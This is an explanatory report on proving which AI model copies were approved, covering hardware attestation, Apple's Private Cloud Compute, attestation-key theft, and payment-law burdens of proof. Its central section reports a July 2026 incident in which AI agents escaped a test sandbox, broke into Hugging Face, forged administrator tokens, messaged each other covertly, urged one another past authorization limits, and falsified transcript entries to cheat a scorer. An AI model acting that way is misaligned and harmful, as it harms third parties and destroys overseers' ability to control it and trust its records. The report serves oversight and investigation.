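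Anthropic had already said in *Frontier Model Security* that it was implementing two-party controls. In May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, a 200-gigabyte file would take about 56 hours to leave, but a version compressed to 50 gigabytes would take about 14, so an alarm would have to catch the compressed copy sooner.

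Other companies make broader promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It lists security for model weights as a common element, which can mean many things besides approval by two people.

Rules about access to weights may not cover starting new instances. Software that serves a model to customers already has access to the weights, so starting another instance might not require anyone to request access. A developer that wanted its two-person rule to cover running copies would have to apply it to deployment orders as well.

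Outsiders also have little basis for judging how these controls work in practice. OpenAI reports outside security audits and certification, which test whether controls work as the company describes. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". If a framework doesn't specify who may approve copying, an inspector who finds two names beside a copy in the log will have to search the company's internal records to learn whether either person had that authority.

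## Proof of what software a server runs: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A launch service's records are only as reliable as its software, and the company that runs the service can change that software. An inspector who doesn't trust the company needs evidence from something the company can't easily alter. Attestation is one source of such evidence. A chip inside the server signs a report of the software the server has loaded. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

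Apple built PCC for privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a server must read a request unencrypted to answer it, so users would normally have to take the operator's word that it doesn't keep their data. Apple wanted outsiders to be able to check this. The same method could show which model weights a server has loaded.

### Measured start-up

A computer starts in stages. A small built-in program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the applications. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next and records the hash before running it. In Intel's version, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores these hashes, and a checker compares them with the expected values.

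Software can only add to the stored value, not overwrite it. The chip joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the pair and keeps the result. In a toy version, the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Three stages with measurements 5, 8 and 3 take the value from 0 to 5, then 58, then 1. If someone replaces the second stage with one that measures 9, the values become 5, 59 and 11.

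The altered stage can't avoid detection, because the previous stage recorded the altered stage's measurement before running it. In the toy version, an attacker could choose a third stage that brought the value back to 1. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the final value. The random number keeps the operator from answering with an old report. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and the checker verifies the signature through a certificate from the chip's maker.

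Apple's servers combine measurement with Secure Boot, which stops a server from running code that Apple hasn't signed. To make sure the hardware is genuine, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. The server gets a certificate only after several Apple teams have rechecked it at the data center with an outside observer watching.

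### The public log

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software it stands for. Apple therefore publishes the measurements of every PCC release in an append-only log, along with the software itself. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the attestations of the available servers and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, stresses that the user's device, not Apple, decides which servers can read the request.

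A device may trust a release before any outsider has examined it, because Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging its measurements, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. If an AI developer ran its launch service on the same terms, a flaw in the approval check could go unnoticed through three months of launches.

Apple also makes the chips in its own servers, issues their certificates and signs their software, so a user who distrusts Apple as an operator still has to trust it as a chip maker. But Apple has to list the servers' software in a public log, so it can't secretly send one user's requests to special software without subverting its own hardware.

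### The move to Google Cloud, and what outsiders found

PCC now runs partly on other companies' hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on June 8, 2026, the most demanding new requests go to Google's data centers, where the servers use NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. Apple planned to phase in the full protections that summer.

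Both changes would help enforce a rule on AI copies. A forger would have to defeat two vendors' hardware, and an inspector could use the ledger to see which machines should provide attestations. Without the ledger, valid attestations from 200 machines would reveal nothing about a machine the company had left out.

Outside researchers have examined PCC since its launch. The security firm Trail of Bits called the design exceptional in *PCC* (2024). For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the part that runs on Apple devices and opened its non-public interfaces so they could send their own queries and benchmark the model. The device enforces the rule about the log, so outsiders need this kind of access to confirm that it does.

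In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher named Drinor describes a more serious flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. It let an attacker write files with full privileges and redirect some of the server's operating data. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, lists the release that fixed it. Drinor worked in a simulated server that Apple provides for research, so no users' data were at risk.

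The flaw also exposed a gap in the attestation. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that PCC measured the approved software but not certain stored files that could change how it behaved. An altered server could therefore look identical to a clean one. A developer could repeat the mistake by keeping its limit of 200 instances in an unmeasured settings file, where someone could raise it to 2,000 without changing the server's attestation.

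### Evidence that a machine loaded a weight file

In the case of the 203 instances, the company's launch service recorded that machine 17 in the East data center started instance East-143. With attestation, the inspector would not have to rely on that record. The program that loads the weights would hash the weight file as it read it and add the hash to the measurements. A valid attestation would then show that a genuine chip, on a machine running publicly listed software, had recorded a weight file with the hash 7be41c09.

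A chip's report doesn't prove when the chip made it, so the time needs a separate step. Suppose an outside witness publishes a random number every hour, and the attestation for East-143 includes the number from 09:00. If a witnessed log received the attestation at 09:42, the chip must have signed it between 09:00 and 09:42. This gives the launch an earliest and a latest time that the company didn't choose.

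The inspector also has to know which machine replied. SC Magazine UK reported in 2026 that a common way of combining attestation with encrypted connections lets an attacker divert them, so a client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a different machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An inspector counting copies should therefore check each chip's identity against a hardware ledger like Apple's instead of relying on network addresses.

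### KNOX and TPM certificates

An attestation made at launch doesn't show which weights produced a particular answer a week later. Two recent designs tie each output to a hash of the weights.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype for regulatory sandboxes, where regulators can observe an AI system in a controlled setting before it reaches the market. The prototype runs AI agents inside protected areas of Intel and NVIDIA processors, which isolate programs and data from the machine's owner. Each time a model is used, KNOX signs a hash that covers the weights, the input and the output. If the company substituted another model, the hash of the weights would change.

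KNOX creates a signing key inside the protected area, and the processor attests to that key instead of signing every record itself. A hardware attestation took about 3 to 5 milliseconds, while each signature with the internal key took about 0.1 milliseconds. With all its checks running, KNOX added at most 0.42% to the time an agent needed for its task. The tests used fairly small models, with 8 to 14 billion weights.

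That figure doesn't include the slowdown from running a model in the protected area, which is less than 7% according to earlier benchmarks that Duddu and colleagues cite. It also leaves out the time for hashing the weights, which the system must do once. Hashing adds little time if it happens during the download.

KNOX can also restrict what an agent does, which is relevant to self-copying. Before a task starts, a planning model lists the expected actions, and KNOX blocks any others. It also limits how many processes the agent may start and controls whether the agent may use the network. In tests, KNOX blocked every unplanned action the agents attempted.

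The evidence for the process and network limits is weaker. The attestation covers the list of limits but doesn't prove that the operating system enforced them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the fix for later work. They also write that a checker could confirm offline that the operating system had enforced a network ban, but by their own description, the checker could confirm only that the ban was on the list.

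The second design is for personal computers and office workstations. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose that software write a record for every answer, containing the time, the device's identifier, the compression level and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's manifest. The computer's TPM signs the record. An auditor or court would then make five checks:

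1. Confirm through the manufacturer's certificate that the TPM is genuine.
2. Check the TPM's signature.
3. Compare the start-up measurements with those of an approved system.
4. Compare the manifest's hash with the one the model's developer published.
5. Hash the answer and compare the result with the record.

Vinjam and Narukulla don't report how much overhead signing every answer adds. Their design depends heavily on the third check because a TPM signs whatever data the software sends it, including a false time or the hash of a model that isn't running. The signature is good evidence of the weights only if the measurements cover the program that writes the record and that program hashes the weights it actually uses.

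Neither design is a commercial product. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found no vendor that offers a hardware-backed certificate for each output. The closest products, from Anthropic and Google, sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning.

### Adding the approval to the attestation

Attestation shows what ran but not who approved it. In the case of the 203 instances, an AI agent used a valid credential to start one of the extra instances. That instance would pass attestation because it had the approved weights, ran the usual software and was in the right building.

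The missing step is to put a hash of the approval in the data that the chip signs. Attestation formats allow this. Intel's has a field for data that the software supplies, and KNOX uses it for a hash that covers its whole record of an agent's actions. A launch program could put the hash of Ruth Haddad's signed approval there. Unmitigated Risk's essay similarly recommends including the hash of a company policy with the evidence that the software applied it.

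The hash is much stronger evidence if the launch program records it before loading the weights. Otherwise the company could start an instance without permission, get a signature the next day and request a new attestation that includes it. A chip's add-only measurements can prevent this:

1. The launch program checks Haddad's signature and the terms of her approval, and refuses to continue if either is wrong.
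2. It adds the hash of the approval to the measurements.
3. It hashes the weight file, compares the result with the hash in the approval and adds it to the measurements.
4. It starts the instance with a new key. The chip signs the measurements, the instance's public key, its launch number and the witness's latest random number.

The measurements depend on the order of the entries, so they would show that the approval came before the weights. This guards against a receipt backdated with a stolen key, because nobody can put the hash of an approval into a measurement before the approval exists.

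The inspector must still confirm that the launch program makes the checks in the first and third steps. A program that skipped them and copied in any hash it received would produce an equally valid attestation. So the inspector must check that the program's own measurement matches a public release that outsiders have examined, as with PCC.

Each chip attests only to its own machine, so 203 machines could each produce a valid attestation under an approval for 200 instances. Enforcing the limit still requires a shared counter, and the launch number in the fourth step links each attestation to that counter. The inspector would also rely on the company's directory to link the signing key to Haddad. The chip provides no evidence of her identity or of whether she read what she signed.

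### Stolen attestation keys

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's private key stays secret. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on the protected areas of server processors, including TEE.fail and WireTap, which let someone with access to a machine obtain its attestation keys. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes how users of two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust, could run work outside the protected area while presenting attestations that it had run inside.

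This is a bigger problem for a rule on AI copies than for a cloud customer's privacy. A cloud customer mainly fears rogue employees of the provider or an intruder, who may have little time alone with a server. Under a rule on copies, the company under suspicion may own the data center and can keep a machine on a workbench for months. With one stolen key, it could run a modified launch program and produce attestations falsely showing that every instance had an approval.

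Apple's defenses against physical attack would only partly help against unapproved AI copies. Its imaging and tamper switches would make it harder to alter a machine secretly, provided that someone other than the developer did the checking. PCC also limits the damage from a compromised server by encrypting each request to only a few servers and hiding who sent it, so that an attacker can't single out one user. Those measures wouldn't help against unapproved copies, because one compromised machine is enough to run one.

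Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's protections and say it would be secure against the recent ones only after manufacturers build defenses. AMD lists mitigations for physical attacks among the features of its EPYC 9006 server processors. Older machines will remain in use, so a regulator might accept attestations only from certain generations of chips. In an April 2026 essay, the blog Unmitigated Risk argued that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestations don't work at scale, though the blog's author supports the technology.

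Even without an attack, attestation moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) says this means relying on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. It also says the approach requires particular graphics processors and doesn't work with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that designs its own AI chips would also be vouching for itself, as Apple does on its own servers.

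Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker, but full proofs take a lot of computation. *FlashProve-Next* cites an earlier system, which it describes as the most efficient known, whose proving time per processor was 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-processor server took to read the prompt. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster method that ties an answer to a commitment, a short tag that no longer matches if someone tampers with the computation. With the LLaMA2 model, it added 0.97% to the server's time. These methods check only the computation and not which machine ran it, so they can't distinguish one approved instance from two identical ones.

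### Machines that never report

The compressed copy on the rented machine would produce no attestation, because nobody requested one. PCC avoids this problem because a server that doesn't attest gets no readable requests from users' devices, which makes it useless for its purpose. A copied model doesn't depend on such requests, so anyone who has the weights can run it on an ordinary computer with attestation switched off.

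A developer can create a similar dependency by encrypting the weights. Vinjam and Narukulla propose that a licensing server check a device's attestation and then send a decryption key that only that device's security chip can unlock. Someone who copied the encrypted file to another machine could not decrypt it. If the server also required human approval, an unapproved machine could not request the key without revealing itself to the server.

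The protection lasts only while every copy of the weights outside approved hardware stays encrypted. An engineer with access to the original weights could make an unencrypted compressed version, and a thief who obtained a device's keys could probably decrypt the weights. The protection doesn't work for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights unencrypted.

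## Reconstructing events from damaged records: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Attestation lets an inspector check a machine even if its operator may be dishonest. In July 2026, investigators had to work with weaker evidence after AI agents falsified some records of their own actions.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when the agents got out of an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could cheat. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported that the agents had copied any model's weights.

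The case is still relevant to a rule about copies, because the investigators needed to know which program had acted, on whose authority and when, and whether anyone had altered the records. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack. An agent here is one run of a model on one task, and a single running instance can serve many agents, so these are not counts of copies.

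### How the two companies' records matched

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity |
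| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking the intrusion to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all workloads using the main model's family are shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down a further checkpoint from the same family |

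Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. An earlier alert, on June 27, had led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

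Comparing records held by separate companies linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. To hide the connection, someone would have had to alter records at both companies. The agents had deep access to both, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

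### Accounts and tokens that identified nobody

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for an internal software store, a server from which agents could download program components. In May, agents began using the store to leave messages for one another. A log of the store could show that the shared account had written a message, but the account name would not identify which workload had written it.

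OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July, after the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. By July 8, agents had found a way to write to the store without logging in, so their next messages had no account name attached. Removing a shared credential helps an investigator only if each program gets its own identity and the system refuses access without one.

Forged administrator tokens did more damage to the evidence. In June the store issued a genuine administrator token in response to a forged one. In July agents stole the key that signs the tokens and used it to make their own. OpenAI reported that on July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

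Once someone has stolen the signing key, a valid administrator token in the logs is no evidence that a person granted administrator access. An investigator would need a separate list of the tokens the company had issued, stored where anyone with the stolen key couldn't edit it. A token missing from that list would probably be a forgery.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and stopped six workloads that models had created. The accounts would be a particular problem for a system of approvals like Schrock's, because an agent with administrator rights over the directory of approvers could add a fictitious approver. Schrock's remedy is to require a second party's signature on every new entry, which would have guarded against this as long as the agents couldn't also forge that signature.

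The six workloads are the closest thing in the incident to unapproved copies, because AI agents started them on a company's machines and nobody at the company had approved them. However, OpenAI did not report that any of the six ran a model.

The agents also had trouble identifying one another. Any agent could post a message under any name, and on July 13 one of them posted under another's name by mistake. Some agents then began signing their messages. METR found 19 public keys and 429 messages signed by the end of that day. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but only an agent's own announcement connected it to a key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, then posted that it had acted on signed authorization.

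An investigator searching these records for signed approvals would therefore have found some in which one AI agent had approved another's act. Unsigned approvals were also common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

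### Altered and missing entries

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified entries so that they showed a command or result other than the real one.

METR describes every case it found as a small and obvious test. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because the AI model that searched for falsified entries missed some. A more ambitious falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. METR argues that agents capable of this would probably have left some cruder attempts along the way, and the search found none. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on the same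 imperfect search.

OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organizations may have examined different logs or attempts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. A court would need both sets of logs to resolve the discrepancy.

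Some agents also edited or deleted log files on the machines where they were working. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a separate mechanism. METR found no case of an agent changing a transcript entry, although many agents wanted to.

The separate mechanism protected old entries from later changes, but an entry could still be false when it was recorded. The mechanism stored whatever the software on the agents' machines reported, and the agents had tampered with that software. Zhang's prototype has a similar weakness because it relies on agents' own reports. A launch record should therefore come from the service that starts the instance, on a machine that the requesting agent can't control.

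The agents' written reasoning was also reliable because they were often frank about cheating, and when METR searched for agents that had disguised their reasoning to mislead the scorer, it found none. METR isn't sure why they falsified their actions but not their reasoning. Nothing prevented them from writing misleading reasoning, so an inspector shouldn't count on the same frankness from agents that expect their reasoning to be inspected.

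Some of the activity was missing because restarts of the agents' machines had wiped recent entries and some transcripts broke off early. To measure the loss, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message store and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages and only the likely author for six more. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, the share of all stored messages that could be traced to an action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

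The same test had earlier exposed a serious gap in the first set of transcripts OpenAI supplied, about 285 chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could find who wrote only three of the 15 messages about the attack in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and traced about a quarter of the messages.

A regulator could use this method on launch records by taking a random sample of events from a source that the launch service doesn't control, such as a data center's scheduling records, and checking whether each has a matching launch entry. The test can't detect anything missing from both sources. In METR's case, that included files that agents had passed to one another through outside services without posting a message.

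Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store on July 6, the new version started empty, without the agents' earlier messages. Responders had preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none of the messages from the ten days before it.

### The checkpoint found on July 29

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it. Staff had reported on July 23 that every workload using that family of models had stopped. On July 29, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family that was receiving little traffic and shut it down, stopping whatever was running from it.

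OpenAI had strong reasons to find every instance, as it was in the middle of a company-wide response watched by outside security experts and the board's safety committee. It also owned the models and ran the systems they were on. Yet its list remained incomplete for six days after staff reported that the work was finished. OpenAI has not said how it found the checkpoint, why it had missed it or who had started it. Nothing suggests that an agent was responsible, and an ordinary research instance that people had forgotten would explain the omission just as well.

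A developer's statement that it has stopped all copies is therefore reliable only if its list of copies is complete. A search for busy models could easily miss one that hardly anyone uses. A loaded model occupies processors even when it is answering no requests, so the scheduling records should show those processors as taken. Every instance must also read the weights from somewhere, so a log of access to the stored files should show which machines have loaded them. A search of these records could start from the registry of devices in the EU code of practice.

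The gap would matter under a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. If such an order had covered the model family from July 23, the overlooked checkpoint would have run in breach for six days, with a maximum penalty of $120 million. The company could reply that it had not defied the order because it believed it had complied. An inspector would then want to see how the company had compiled its list.

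The case also shows why an approval should specify which models it covers. OpenAI's measures applied at different times to one research model, its family of checkpoints and the models derived from it. If an approval named only "the research model", it would be open to dispute whether it covered the checkpoint that turned up on July 29.

### Testing the five claims on these records

If one of the agents had started an extra instance of its own model during the test, and a regulator had asked OpenAI whether anyone had approved it, the records would have supported some of the five claims much better than others.

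The regulator could probably have learned which model was involved. METR concluded that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. But both reports identify models by name, and one name can cover many checkpoints. Showing exactly which weights the extra instance had loaded would have required a hash recorded at launch.

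The transcripts could also have shown that an AI agent, not an engineer, had started the instance, which would have settled a central question under the Beijing rule against self-copying. By the end of its work, METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, even though the message store had no reliable account names. Identifying the human approver would be much harder. OpenAI allowed the cybersecurity tests to resume on July 7, but neither report names the person who made that decision. OpenAI may have an internal record of it.

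The best evidence of what was approved would be the instructions given to the agents. According to METR, these made clear that an agent should use only the software flaw specified in its task. The agents understood the limit. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server" and then named Hugging Face's infrastructure as outside that permission. Outsiders have to trust METR's description because, as Forlini noted, OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt.

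The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not the time of each action. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't restore the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, and spaced the actions in between evenly. These estimates could show that an approval came before a launch only if the two were far enough apart.

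METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. This was accurate enough to put the main stages of the attack in order. It would be too imprecise for Ruth Haddad's specimen receipt, in which the signature comes 25 seconds before the launch service uses the approval. One estimate in ten was off by more than about a minute, so the estimates could easily put those two events in the wrong order.

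The records would have been weakest as proof that no approval existed. If launch records had been lost at the same rate as the transcripts, the record of a genuine approval would have had nearly a one-in-ten chance of being missing, so neither OpenAI nor an engineer accused of approving the instance could have relied on the absence of a record.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

Almost everything outsiders know about the state of these records comes from an inquiry whose terms OpenAI helped set. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the first messages between agents in May and the days from July 14 to 19, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation.

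OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them and pick out passages for people to check.

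Sol's mistakes included leaving a large amount of data out of one draft figure and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it described some malicious acts too favorably. METR saw no case of Sol lying but could not rule it out. The investigators judged that reading the material without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

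In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that OpenAI had decided who investigated its own model and what they saw. They credited the company with inviting outsiders at all and described the three investigators as among the most respected in their field. They also reported that one of the three, Redwood's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, had half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer for outside investigation.

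The inquiry also fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and eventually received nearly complete transcripts.

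The investigators judged the exercise more favorably, saying that it "sets an excellent precedent" and praising OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions while they drafted the report and negotiated its redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure helps readers weigh the report, but lawyers for a company or a regulator could use it to attack the parts they disliked.

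The choice of dates did the most harm to the evidence. OpenAI copied the message store on July 20. By July 19, agents had administrator rights on the systems that held it and could probably have deleted or changed messages. METR saw agents try and fail to do so before July 14 and considered later tampering unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the excluded days. OpenAI's own report covers those days, and CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI hired, helped check its key findings. A regulator would want to choose its own dates and copy the records before the company under investigation had finished repairing its systems.

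OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and put together the fuller set of transcripts before the last visit. The investigators discovered only on that visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts they had been relying on.

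## When a recorded approval is disputed: payment fraud law

The forged tokens in the Hugging Face incident looked valid although no person had granted them. Banks deal with a milder version of this problem every day. For example, a bank's records show that €5,000 was sent with the right password, but the customer says someone else sent it. Payment law determines who must prove that a recorded approval was genuine, and who bears the loss when nobody can.

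European Union law puts the burden of proof on the bank when a customer denies approving a payment. In the United States, a business and its bank can agree on a security check in advance, and a payment that passes the check can bind the business even if nobody there approved it.

### What a European bank has to prove

The European Union's current rules are in *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). It separates authentication, the bank's check on who is using an account or card, from authorization, the customer's consent to the payment.

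Article 72 applies when a customer denies having authorized a payment. Its first paragraph, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown or other fault in its service affected the payment.

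A bank that proves all this may still lose, because under the article's second paragraph the recorded use of a card or banking app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must bring supporting evidence. *The Payment Services Regulations 2009* (2009), a UK law that predates PSD2, had nearly the same wording.

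Under the words "not necessarily", a judge can still find a login record convincing in a particular case. For the €5,000 payment, the bank might add that the order came from the customer's own phone, or that the customer had paid the same person before. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a stolen card or password, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

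PSD2 protects companies less than consumers, because it lets a business customer and its bank agree that Article 72 won't apply. A rule on AI copies modeled on Article 72 would have to exclude this option, or developers and their suppliers could remove the burden of proof by contract.

### From "authenticated" to "authorised"

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these provisions, but it is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators reached a political deal on November 26, 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. As of November 2, the European Parliament still had to vote on the text before it could be signed and published (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two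 clocks*, 2026). According to Berryman, the chair of the responsible committee said in May that she would recommend accepting it unamended. The regulation's measures would apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to a news agency report from the day of the Council's vote (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*, 2026).

The main change is that the bank must prove the payment was "authorised", where PSD2 says "authenticated". The new word is in the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) released in April, and it was already in the Commission's original draft, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 55 Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions* (2023). Under PSD2, a bank can meet its stated burden with login records, and whether the customer consented is a separate question. The new text requires the bank to prove consent itself.

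Several other provisions bear on disputed approvals:

- A payment doesn't count as authorized if a third party started or changed it without the customer's consent, including by using credentials obtained by fraud.
- Even strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of check such as a password and a phone, is not necessarily enough to prove authorization.
- Before deciding against the customer, the bank must ask for the customer's account of events and take it into consideration. It can't treat silence alone as proof that the customer approved the payment.
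- A customer who has approved a series of payments can withdraw consent, and later payments in the series are then unauthorized.

The text also requires banks, by default, to wait four hours before applying an increase that a customer makes online to a spending limit. Otherwise, a fraudster could talk a victim into raising the limit and empty the account at once. A launch service could likewise delay a change from 200 instances to 2,000, giving the approver time to notice if someone else made it.

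Payment law also covers approvals that leave out the amount. When a hotel or car rental firm charges a card, the customer may have agreed to pay without knowing how much. The customer can claim a refund if the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, the contract and the circumstances. For an approval that said only "start the support model", a similar test would depend on how many instances the company usually ran. This test would probably excuse the accidental replacement in the case of the 203 instances, but not 2,000 copies.

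A European customer and bank may agree that the customer can authorize a payment after it has happened. This rule would not suit AI copies, because authorization after the copying would come too late, as with ratification in Mandato.

### Orders that bind a customer who never gave them

In the United States, wire transfers and similar payments between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A separate federal law covers most electronic payments by consumers and requires the bank to prove that a payment was authorized.

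Section 4A-202 starts with the ordinary case. A payment order binds a customer who authorized it, or whose agent did. The section then adds a second route, under which an order is effective "whether or not authorized" if four conditions hold:

1. The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders really come from the customer.
2. The procedure is a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorized orders.
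3. The bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.
4. The bank also proves that it obeyed any written agreement or instruction from the customer that limited which orders it could accept.

The judge decides whether a procedure was reasonable based on the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. A procedure automatically counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a better one that was reasonable for that customer, and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that passed the weaker check. The parties can't contract out of the reasonableness test, so on this point American law protects a business more firmly than PSD2 does.

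Section 4A-203 gives two exceptions. The bank can agree in writing to take on more of the risk. The customer can also avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had trusted with payments or security, or from anyone who got into its systems or obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. The customer's fault doesn't matter, so a company whose own computer leaked the password can't use this exception even if it took good care of the computer. It might be able to if the thief stole the password from the bank.

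If an order is neither authorized nor effective, the bank must refund the money with interest.

### Patco and Choice Escrow

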